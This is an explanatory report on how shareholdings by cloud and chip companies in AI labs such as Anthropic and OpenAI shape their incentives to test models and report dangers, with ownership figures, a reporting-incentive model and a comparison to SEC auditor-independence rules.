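# Equity ties between AI labs and outside parties, and their effect on safety scrutiny

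## Who owns shares in AI labs, and which of them could check the labs?

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). They need vast amounts of computing power, which they have paid for partly by selling shares. Many of the largest buyers of those shares also sell the labs chips and computing power. Charities own shares too, and some proposals would also make the US government and news publishers shareholders. Several of these owners could check a lab, meaning they could notice that a model is dangerous and act on it, but owning part of the lab might make them less willing to do so.

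A cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, may host an AI lab's model, keep a fee on each sale and own a seventh of the lab. If one of its engineers finds that a short series of prompts gets the model to write working attack code, the company can tell the lab and wait for a fix, tell the government, or stop selling the model immediately. A quiet fix costs the company almost nothing, while a public warning may cut the value of its stake by billions, and halting sales would also end its fees. Amazon, which now owns about a seventh of Anthropic, faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it warned the US government about an Anthropic model.

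### Shares, notes and strategic investors

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company, through shares or through rights that can become shares. Ordinary shares carry votes, which holders use to elect directors. Non-voting shares carry the same claim on the company's value but no vote. Anthropic calls its non-voting shares Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company's shares began trading, the holders of Class N are "primarily strategic business partners". A Class N share generally turns into a voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

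A convertible note is a loan to a company that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Until then the lender is a creditor, but its eventual profit depends on the share price, so a convertible note belongs with the equity stakes when assessing scrutiny of the labs.

A strategic investor is also the company's supplier, customer, reseller or competitor. Google is all four to Anthropic, while a pension fund that holds Anthropic shares is not a strategic investor. Strategic investment extends well beyond the famous labs. In *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, Kim and Widder (2025) examined records of start-up investments by Amazon, Google and Microsoft and found that each was the sole investor in more than half of the deals it joined. Some of Google's start-up programmes require participants to use Google's cloud, so investing on those terms is partly a way to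 acquire customers.

These equity ties create conflicts of interest, situations in which a party's own interest could bias a judgement that others rely on. A conflict can exist even if that interest never biases a judgement.

### Four acts of scrutiny

Safety scrutiny consists of four acts. A checker looks for dangers by testing a model or reviewing a lab's conduct. It can then make a private report only to the lab, or an outside report to a government, the press or the public. It can also impose a sanction itself, such as refusing to host the model.

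Looking for flaws, telling the lab, telling outsiders and sanctioning the lab need separate names because a stake affects an investor's incentive for each differently. An investor has good reason to look for flaws, since an undetected one can ruin the value of its stake, and good reason to tell the lab, which may fix the flaw before customers hear of it. But telling outsiders about a danger can cut sales, bring in regulators and lower the share price, and the investor bears part of each loss. If it sanctions the lab, it also loses fees of its own. An investor could therefore report flaws diligently to the lab but never disclose them publicly, so a good record of private reports is weak evidence that it would go to a regulator.

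### Anthropic's owners

The best ownership figures are for Anthropic, because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose who already holds them. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to the final prospectus of November 2026 (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion.

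Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if fully converted. It can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the public offering, so on those terms the remaining notes stay loans for now. Google's contract limits it to 15% of Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately. The buyers were the cloud companies Google and Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). All but Micron and TSMC Partners were already supplying Anthropic with chips or computing power, directly or through other firms. Google put in about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Google's purchase counted towards financing it had already promised,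 and AMD's towards an existing commitment to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

Other contracts tie these companies to Anthropic more closely than their shares do. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) counted at least $269 billion in such commitments, including those to Microsoft, in the October version of the filing.

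*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic, instead of cash, as rent for chip equipment. Broadcom therefore leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money, as well as owning shares in it. Under the contracts filed for the IPO, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and two charities have given the votes on their Anthropic shares to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

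Anthropic also receives money through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy software using their existing cloud accounts. The marketplaces bill the customer and pass the payment on to Anthropic after taking a fee, as EconoTimes explains in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Sales through the marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

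None of these investors chooses Anthropic's directors. A single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, elects the other four. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so the company took the view that people without a stake are the safer choice to pick a majority of its board.

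### OpenAI's and xAI's owners

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, and its ownership figures are rougher. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% and Microsoft held 27%. Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that, of the two, only the Foundation appoints the board. Microsoft's 27% dates from the 2025 agreement, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. OpenAI has since issued many new shares, so both percentages are out of date.

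OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of that new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. At the same time, OpenAI signed a partnership with Amazon and a deal for computing capacity with Nvidia. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026) reports that the round grew to about $122 billion, at a valuation of about $852 billion, and that SoftBank holds about 13% in total. Those figures imply that the new shares make up roughly 14% of the company. If Microsoft bought none of them, its stake fell from 27% to about 23%. Amazon holds roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

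The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). How much it can give in future depends heavily on the value of OpenAI, which it controls.

Less information is available about who owns xAI, which Elon Musk has merged into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Jing, who worked on the US government's study of AI partnerships and now writes about them for the website ProMarket, names Nvidia as an investor in xAI but gives no percentage. Jing also discloses owning shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

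The table gives the main outside holdings as of December 2026.

| Lab and holder | Size of stake | Votes | Other dealings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6%, plus convertible notes | None | Rents it computing power, resells Claude, sells rival models, owns part of OpenAI | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic: Google | 13.4% | None | Rents it computing power, resells Claude, sells rival models | Lichtenberg |
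| Anthropic: Microsoft | $5 billion promised in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | None on the new shares | Rents it computing power, resells Claude, owns part of OpenAI | Fortune, Zinner |
| Anthropic: Nvidia | $10 billion promised in 2025, plus shares bought in November 2026 | None on the new shares | Chips | Fortune, Zinner |
| Anthropic: AMD, Broadcom | $2.5 billion and about $1 billion bought in November 2026 | None on the new shares | Chips and equipment; Broadcom also lends | Zinner |
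| Anthropic: Micron, TSMC Partners | Part of the $26 billion private sale | None on the new shares | Make memory and chips for the whole industry | Zinner |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, plus rights to more | Appoints the board | Controls the company | Pritchard |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | 27% in October 2025, perhaps 23% now | Does not appoint the board | Hosts and resells its models, has rights to its technology | 金融界 |
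| OpenAI: SoftBank | About 13% | Does not appoint the board | No supply deal announced with the 2026 investment | IT之家 |
| OpenAI: Amazon | About 5% | Does not appoint the board | Partnership signed with the investment | Insider Monkey |
| OpenAI: Nvidia | $30 billion, about 3.5% at the price of the round | Does not appoint the board | Chips | IT之家 |
| xAI (in SpaceX): Nvidia | No percentage reported | Not reported | Chips | Jing |

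### What comes with the shares

A shareholder without a vote may still learn a great deal about a lab. The best evidence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions and hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The report came out a year later. Staff blacked out much of the detail to protect trade secrets, and they often refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

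At least one partnership between a cloud company and an AI lab gave the cloud company's executives the right to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company the right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Other rights concern knowledge, and these matter more for safety. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as the models themselves, training methods and source code, sometimes with a right to test it. In at least one, employees of one partner could work inside the other's teams, which one company described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One contract in effect barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its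 partner's cloud, so the partner would have the model at least as early as the public. Cloud companies also saw confidential sales and customer figures, including weekly revenue trends in one case.

The staff were studying competition and worried that a cloud company would use what it learned to build rival products. None of the three "areas to watch" in their report is about dangerous models. They did not establish how often the companies used these rights, though they note that use of the consultation rights varied. Their documents stop in September 2024, before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's public offering. Still, an engineer who can study a partner's model closely enough to copy its methods can probably also study it closely enough to find a dangerous flaw.

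Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the study, told the news site Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Both statements are about business rivalry, not about whether an investor would keep quiet about a dangerous model. Anthropic fears that the cloud companies will keep scarce capacity for themselves or for other labs they have invested in, or exploit what they see of its prices and operations.

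Rivalry might even help, because a competitor that finds a danger in Claude would win some of Claude's customers by publicizing it. Owning shares in Anthropic weakens that incentive. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the big technology companies' stakes as hedges on their own AI work, so Amazon profits through its Anthropic shares if Claude beats Amazon's models. Amazon would also lose money on those shares by publicizing a danger in Claude.

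### Which holders could check a lab

To check a lab, a shareholder needs some access to the model and something it can do or withhold, neither of which requires voting rights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have both. They run the labs' models on their own machines, they employ people who can judge what they see because they build AI themselves, and they could stop selling a model. That would hurt Anthropic, which gets 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, but the cloud company would also lose its fees and put at risk a customer that has promised it years of rent, including more than $100 billion each to Amazon and Google.

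Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have leverage over the labs but know much less about how their models behave, since selling a chip does not show the seller how a model answers its users. They have rights over payments and deliveries, though Zinner cautions that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Jing worries that Nvidia will favour the labs it partly owns when chips are scarce, but adds that no public evidence suggests it has. Nvidia is also unusual in owning parts of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it would lose little from a scandal that sends customers from one lab to another, but a lot from a danger that leads governments to restrict all the labs.

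As far as the reported deals show, Micron, TSMC Partners and SoftBank mostly just hold shares. Like any large investor, they can ask questions and sell their shares. The OpenAI Foundation has much more power, because it could order tests or hold back a release through the board, but it is hardly an outsider.

SpaceX, by comparison, has no reported stake in Anthropic. Since April 2026 it has had a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power, while competing with it through xAI. Jing argues that such a supplier inevitably learns about a customer's training schedules and the design of its models. If SpaceX found something alarming, it would have no shares to protect. Disclosing the problem could damage a competitor, but it could also lose SpaceX the contract.

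Comparisons that separate the effect of owning shares in a lab from the effect of doing business with it are rare, because the same company usually has shares, rent and resale fees at stake. If Amazon kept silent about a danger in Claude, an observer could not easily tell whether it was protecting its stake or its sales. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon total $110 billion over ten years, and Amazon must still pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that. By that measure, Amazon has more to lose on its shares than on the computing it rents to Anthropic.

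## How does a stake change the decision to look for dangers and report them?

Owning part of a lab can give an investor a financial reason to warn outsiders about a danger as well as a reason to stay silent. A warning lowers the value of the lab's shares, but an accident often lowers it more. An investor who learns of a dangerous flaw therefore has to compare a smaller, certain loss with a larger one that may never happen. A simple model of this comparison shows when each reason is stronger.

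### The reporting decision

Suppose an investor owns a share s of a lab and knows that the lab's model has a dangerous flaw. If the investor reports the flaw outside the lab, the lab fixes it but loses L in value, because customers leave or regulators step in. If the investor stays silent, an accident follows with probability q. The accident would cut the lab's value by M and do harm H outside the lab, which the lab does not pay for. The investor would bear a fraction h of that external harm. A cloud company, for example, might have to clean up an attack on its own machines.

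Reporting also brings the investor a gain K, such as a better reputation, a lawsuit avoided or a weakened competitor, and costs the investor R in lost business with the lab. Neither amount depends on the size of the stake.

Reporting therefore changes the investor's wealth by −sL + K − R, while silence costs it q(sM + hH) on average. The investor does better by reporting if

s(qM − L) + qhH + K − R > 0.

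The stake appears only in the first term, s(qM − L). It encourages reporting if q, the chance of an accident, is greater than L/M, and discourages it if q is lower. A larger stake strengthens this effect but never reverses it.

### Amazon's holding

Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price. For illustration, we can assume that an outside report would cut Anthropic's value by 5% and an accident would cut it by 40%. If the chance of an accident is 10%, silence costs Amazon's shares 4% of their value on average and a report costs them 5%, so the stake favours silence by about $1.6 billion. If the chance is 20%, silence costs 8% on average, and the stake favours reporting by about $4.8 billion. The two costs are equal when the chance of an accident is 12.5%.

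Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth $161 billion, but multiplying its 14.6% stake by the $1.5 trillion headline valuation gives $219 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, attributes the difference to two share counts. Amazon owns 14.6% of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, which are worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion valuation covers about 18.1 billion shares because it includes those that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and to Amazon itself when its convertible notes turn into shares. Amazon's present shares are 10.7% of that larger count. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, likewise describes the headline valuation as "fully diluted", the usual term for a count that includes such future shares.

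Lichtenberg calculates that the shares Amazon could still get for its notes were worth about another $128 billion at the offer price. If those shares are counted in full, the stake would give Amazon a financial incentive of $2.9 billion against reporting in the first case and $8.7 billion in favour of it in the second. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Anthropic traded at $112.71 on the morning of 2 December. Using that price would raise every figure based on the offer price by more than a third.

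Amazon's business with Anthropic could still discourage reporting more than its Anthropic shares do, even though the shares are worth more in total. Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $11 billion a year, or 6% of the current revenue of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, according to *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026). Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $16.6 billion in the second quarter. At a similar profit margin, the Anthropic contract would earn Amazon roughly $4 billion a year. If reporting created a one-in-ten risk of losing that profit for ten years, the expected loss would be about $4 billion, more than the $1.6 billion incentive against reporting that comes from the shares. That probably overstates R, because Anthropic owes the minimum payments in any case and only orders above the minimum are at risk.

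### Harm that the owners do not bear

Society benefits from a report if the expected damage from silence, q(M + H), is greater than L. The investor's stake reflects only qM. When L is between qM and q(M + H), the stake discourages the investor from making a report that would benefit society.

In the Anthropic example, L is $55 billion and M is $440 billion. Suppose that an accident would also do $660 billion of external harm. Society would then benefit from a report whenever the chance of an accident was above 5%, but Amazon's shares would give it a reason not to report until the chance reached 12.5%. A larger external harm widens the gap between these thresholds, because it lowers society's threshold and leaves the owner's unchanged. Society's threshold may also be below 5%, since some of the value that Anthropic lost would move to other labs along with its customers.

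Amazon would bear some of the external harm through its own customers and computers. If the chance of an accident is 10%, Amazon would have to bear about 2.4% of the $660 billion in external harm to offset the $1.6 billion incentive its shares give it not to report.

Courts could make the lab pay for the harm, which would turn H into part of M. But shareholders have limited liability, so if the lab cannot pay what it owes, they can lose their shares, but victims cannot normally pursue them for the rest. M therefore cannot exceed the lab's entire value, however large the harm.

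If there were a 2% chance of an accident that would wipe out Anthropic, the expected loss on Amazon's shares would be $3.2 billion, while a report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost Amazon $8.1 billion. Amazon would therefore expect to lose $4.8 billion more on its shares by reporting the danger than by staying silent, whether the accident would do $1.1 trillion of damage or $11 trillion. At $11 trillion, the expected damage is $220 billion, four times what the report would cost Anthropic's owners. If a report lowers a lab's value by 5%, reporting an accident risk below 5% has an expected cost to shareholders on their stake, however much damage the accident would do.

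Limited liability protects Amazon as a shareholder, but not necessarily as a reseller. If a court could hold Amazon responsible for selling a model it knew to be dangerous, K would include the liability Amazon avoids by reporting. Only Amazon's own wealth would limit that liability.

### Telling only the lab

Suppose a private report leads to a quiet fix that costs the lab C and works with probability p. Compared with silence, the report changes the value of the investor's shares by s(pqM − C). Since C is usually far smaller than L, a private report can benefit the investor even when the chance of an accident is low.

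The table assumes that a quiet fix costs 0.5% of Anthropic's value and works 80% of the time. The other assumptions are unchanged, including $660 billion of external harm. Each figure is relative to staying silent.

| Chance of an accident | Outside report: effect on Amazon's shares | Private report: effect on Amazon's shares | Outside report: gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$6.8 billion | +$0.2 billion | −$33 billion |
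| 5% | −$4.8 billion | +$1.8 billion | 0 |
| 10% | −$1.6 billion | +$4.3 billion | +$55 billion |
| 12.5% | 0 | +$5.6 billion | +$83 billion |
| 20% | +$4.8 billion | +$9.5 billion | +$165 billion |

Amazon's shares do better with a private report in every row. Society often does too, because a quiet fix removes most of the danger at little cost, but it does better with an outside report when the remaining danger is large. With a 30% chance of an accident and a fix that fails one time in five, the expected damage after a private report is still $66 billion. An outside report would remove that damage at an extra cost of about $50 billion, so society would be better off with one, but Amazon's shares would be worth $3.4 billion more on average if Amazon told only Anthropic.

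If the lab ignores the private report, the investor is back where it started, choosing between silence and an outside report.

### Choosing whether to look

An investor first has to decide whether to test the model. Let c be the cost of testing, f the chance that there is a flaw to find, and B the benefit of the best response to finding it. Testing is worthwhile if fB is greater than c. If the investor is free to choose its response, B cannot be negative, because the investor can always do nothing.

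Under those assumptions, a stake gives an investor good reason to look for dangers. If a flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident, finding it and telling Anthropic raises the expected value of Amazon's shares by $4.3 billion. If one model in ten has such a flaw, Amazon could spend up to $430 million testing each model without losing money on average.

With a duty to tell the government about every flaw, each discovery would reduce the value of Amazon's shares by $1.6 billion on average. Testing a model would then have an expected cost of $160 million even if the tests were free, so Amazon would prefer not to know about flaws if it considered only its shares. An internal email about a danger can have a similar effect, because a court may treat a company that knew about the danger more harshly than one that did not.

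A reporting duty can still be useful. If half of the flaws Amazon might find carried a 10% chance of an accident and half carried 20%, a discovery would benefit its shares by $1.6 billion on average, so Amazon would still have reason to test. The duty discourages testing mainly when the investor expects to find flaws that are costly to reveal and unlikely to hurt the lab. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring tests as well as reports.

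### How much the stake matters to its holder

$1.6 billion is a small sum for Amazon. Liverance puts Amazon's Anthropic shares at 5.5% of the company's market value of roughly $2.9 trillion, and $1.6 billion is about 0.06% of that value. Amazon's market value rose by about $107 billion on the day Anthropic set its offer price.

The stake looks much larger in Amazon's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income from all its businesses. Executives who answer for quarterly profits may therefore care more about Anthropic's value than one would expect from the 5.5%.

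A tiny stake in a lab can matter far more to a small company than to a large one. A publisher worth $20 million, including $5 million of Anthropic shares received for the use of its articles, would own less than 0.0005% of Anthropic, but a quarter of its wealth would depend on the lab. If the chance of an accident were 10%, running a story about the flaw would reduce the expected value of its shares by $50,000. If the story brought in $30,000 from new subscribers, that loss would make it unprofitable. Amazon's gain in reputation, by contrast, could plausibly exceed $1.6 billion, because it sells to so many other customers. A holder's gain from reporting tends to grow with its size, so the relevant measure is the stake relative to the holder's wealth, not the percentage of the lab it owns.

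Edmans and Holderness (2017), in *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, also argue that a stake's dollar value, or its weight in the investor's portfolio, could matter as much as the percentage owned. Their reason for considering the portfolio, however, is that an investor with many other holdings may have little time for any one of them, so a stake that is a small part of its wealth may get less attention. A small stake relative to wealth could therefore make an investor freer to report a danger but less likely to notice it.

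### Large shareholders as monitors

Economists have often treated large shareholders as a remedy for weak oversight. When a company has many small owners, each may gain too little from checking on its managers to justify the effort. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) models a large minority shareholder as a partial solution to this problem.

Edmans and Holderness set out the basic argument. Suppose that intervening costs an investor c and raises the company's value by Δ. An investor with a share s pays the whole cost but receives only sΔ, so it intervenes only if c is no greater than sΔ. It therefore passes up interventions that cost more than sΔ but less than Δ, even though the owners as a group would gain from them. An investor with a larger stake passes up fewer of these interventions, and a sole owner would pass up none.

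Large stakes can also encourage investors to look harder. *The Effect of a Large Shareholder on Corporate Value* presents a model in which concentrated ownership leads the largest shareholder to get more precise information about how hard the manager is working. But the shareholder also takes on more risk by having so much money in one company.

Reporting a danger fits this theory if Δ is qM − L. A larger stake makes an outside report more likely when that amount is positive, as the theory predicts, but makes silence more likely when it is negative, because silence then protects the company's value. Even a sole owner would stay silent about a flaw that mostly harmed other people, unless something else made reporting worthwhile. In the basic model of Edmans and Holderness, more monitoring is always better for society, but that model includes no harm to outsiders.

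The large investors in AI labs may also have less influence than the theory assumes. Zeckhauser and Pound found that the largest gains from large shareholders come when investors think the shareholder is trying to take control. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot credibly threaten to do that.

Shareholders could still sell their shares, which economists call "exit", as opposed to "voice", which means pressing managers directly. Edmans and Holderness give the example of the investor Kirk Kerkorian, who failed to persuade General Motors to accept bids by Renault and Nissan for stakes in the company and sold his 14 million shares in 2006. In theory, managers who care about the share price will perform better if they know that a well-informed investor might sell. But this threat protects the public only from dangers that would also hurt shareholders, and no one can tell from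 a sale what the danger is.

An investor who can sell easily may also have less reason to fix a problem. Edmans and Holderness describe how such an investor could "cut and run" by selling to buyers who do not know about the problem. Suppose that the chance of an accident were 20%, and that Amazon had a 50% chance of selling all its shares at full price before any accident. Reporting the danger would then lose Amazon an expected $1.6 billion on its stake, whereas it would gain an expected $4.8 billion if it could not sell early. Insider-trading law restricts such sales, and Liverance reports that Amazon has said it is keeping its shares. The ability to trade can also encourage oversight, because an investor who plans to improve a company can buy more shares before the price rises.

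### Collusion between checker and checked

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) models a supervisor that reports to one party about another and may side with the party it supervises. This model is closer to the problem of safety scrutiny than theories of large shareholders are. Those theories concern whether an investor will protect the other owners, but safety scrutiny also has to protect the public.

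In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample for faults, and their employer relies on the engineer's report. If the employer can see and control every payment, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both can gain by hiding faults and sharing the proceeds. In the extreme case, the reports become worthless and the employer has no reason to hire an engineer. Tirole expects most such rewards to be favours rather than money, and cites studies of French state organisations in which foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little.

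In the AI case, the public is in the employer's position, Amazon is in the engineer's and Anthropic is in the worker's. Anthropic does not need to pay Amazon secretly for its silence, because Amazon owns shares in Anthropic. If silence prevents a $55 billion fall in Anthropic's value, Amazon avoids an $8.1 billion loss on those shares. Tirole's employer can offset a payment it sees by adjusting the engineer's pay, but the public has no contract with Amazon that it could adjust. Disclosing the stake therefore warns people about the incentive but does not remove it.

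Tirole adds that long relationships make collusion easier, which may help explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon runs until 2036.

In Tirole's model, collusion does no damage if the supervisor bears all the gains and losses that matter to the employer and does not mind the risk. A shareholder would qualify for this exception only if it bore all of the harm to the public (H) as well as all of the lab's gains and losses. It bears only part of those gains and losses, and little of H.

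Later models show that collusion is sometimes easier to prevent. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that preventing it costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, roughly evidence that others can verify, such as a set of prompts that reliably produces attack code. An impression that a lab is rushing its safety tests would not qualify. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, find that the employer can ignore the possibility of a supervisor being paid to stop looking if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Both results depend on an employer that designs the supervisor's contract. Nobody has hired Amazon to check Anthropic on the public's behalf, so neither result offers much reassurance about investors.

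### What the model leaves out

The reporting model assumes that an outside report always prevents the accident. But the lab may fail to fix the flaw, or attackers may learn about it from the warning. Either possibility makes reporting less valuable to owners and to society.

The model also assumes that only one party could report the flaw. If somebody else is likely to reveal it soon, silence protects the share price only briefly, so the stake matters less in both directions. But the investor may gain more from speaking first, because its reputation could suffer if people later learned that it had known.

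Several people in a company can influence whether it reports a danger, and their incentives may differ. The engineer who finds a flaw may own no shares in the lab, while the executive who decides what to do about it may have promised investors higher profits. Anyone who handles the report between them can stop it.

The model's most important omission is unconscious bias. It assumes that the investor knows the chance of an accident and calculates accurately, but in practice someone has to estimate that chance, and a stake may influence the estimate. If the true chance is 15%, Amazon's shares give it an incentive of about $1.6 billion to report the danger. An executive who believes the chance is 11% would conclude that the shares give Amazon an incentive of about $1 billion not to report it. Larger fines for hiding a danger could deter someone who is deliberately keeping quiet, but would have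 much less effect on someone who sincerely thinks the danger is minor.

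## Why may a financial auditor own no shares in a client?

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks them. The auditor examines a sample of the records, for example by asking banks to confirm balances or comparing recorded sales with signed contracts. It then publishes an opinion on whether the statements are fair. Shareholders, lenders and potential investors rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the records themselves.

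An auditor carries out all four acts of scrutiny: it looks for errors, tells the managers about them, reports to the public and can refuse to approve the accounts. The client pays for this work, yet the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an auditor owes its allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public, and must keep "total independence from the client at all times". US regulators still rely on that passage, as in a 2024 Federal Register notice on auditing standards.

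### Independence in fact and in appearance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, defines an independent auditor in Rule 2-01 of its Regulation S-X. Under the general standard in the current text, the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if it cannot judge the client's accounts objectively and impartially (a failure in fact), or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot (a failure in appearance).

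Under the appearance test, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone was biased. An auditor with a stake may sincerely believe a doubtful figure is acceptable, just as an executive with a stake may sincerely underestimate the danger of an AI model, and nobody can observe either person's state of mind. The test also protects auditors from rumour, since the imagined investor knows the facts.

In applying the standard, the SEC first considers whether a tie gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, leaves the auditor checking its own work, or puts the auditor in the role of the client's manager, employee or advocate. The rule then lists particular ties that disqualify an auditor, but an auditor can avoid all of them and still fail the general standard.

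### Direct and indirect investments

An auditor is not independent if the accounting firm, or any "covered person" in it, has a direct investment of any size in the client, including stocks, bonds, notes or options. Covered persons include the people who work on the audit, those who supervise them, partners and managers who do at least ten hours of other work for the client, and the partners in the lead auditor's office. The rule also applies to their spouses and dependants.

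The ban on owning any shares in a client applies only to the audit firm itself and to people close to the audit. Other partners and professional staff may own some shares, provided they do not, alone or as a group, control the client or hold more than 5% of it.

An indirect investment, such as a holding through a fund, disqualifies the auditor only if it is material. Accountants usually judge materiality against the holder's wealth. A covered person may own up to 5% of a diversified investment fund that holds the client's shares. But if a fund is not diversified in the legal sense and has 20% or more of its money in the client, the SEC treats the holding as direct, so it disqualifies the auditor whatever its size. The same applies to any fund whose investment decisions the auditor helps to make.

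The rule also lets people and firms resolve a disqualifying stake by selling it in time. Someone who inherits a client's shares has up to 30 days to sell them. A firm with shares in a prospective client can take on the audit if it sells them before signing the engagement letter or starting work, whichever comes first.

An auditor is also not independent if the client has made, or agreed to make, any direct investment in the accounting firm.

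### Loans and business relationships

Most loans between an auditor and its client disqualify the auditor, whichever is the lender. Loans between the auditor and a shareholder with significant influence over the client do too. Exceptions cover ordinary borrowing from a bank, such as car loans and student loans on normal terms.

The rule also bans any direct business relationship with the client, and any indirect one that is material. An auditor may still sell the client professional services that are not on a separate list of banned services, and may buy the client's products as an ordinary consumer. An accounting firm that audits Anthropic can therefore use Claude at work, but it cannot go into business with Anthropic to sell Claude.

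Ernst & Young (EY) broke this part of the rule through a joint business with PeopleSoft, a software company that it audited. As a penalty, it could not take on new public-company audit clients for six months. The Dig's *Auditor independence*, by the accounting journalist Francine McKenna, compares this case with the audit industry's current deals with AI labs.

Deloitte, PwC and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, have all announced deals with Anthropic. McKenna inferred in *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* (The Dig, 2026) that only EY, the fourth, was still free to audit Anthropic. That depends on the terms of each deal, because merely buying a client's software is not a banned relationship. But in a field with few qualified firms, business deals alone can leave no independent firm to do the checking.

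### Recent changes to the rule

The SEC has relaxed several parts of Rule 2-01 since 2019, but not the ban on direct investment. *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships*, the 2019 amendment on loans, dropped a test based on whether a shareholder who lends to or borrows from the auditor owns more than 10% of the client. The SEC now considers whether that shareholder has significant influence over the client.

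The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) then exempted student loans and small consumer debts, and applied the significant-influence test to business relationships with shareholders. It also narrowed the group of related companies that auditors must treat as part of the client. As Cohen & Co's *SEC Modernizes Auditor Independence Rules* explains, a sister company now counts only if both it and the client are material to the company that controls them (the "dual materiality threshold"). The ban on direct investments is the same in the current text as in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), which gives the rule as it stood in April 2021, before these amendments took effect.

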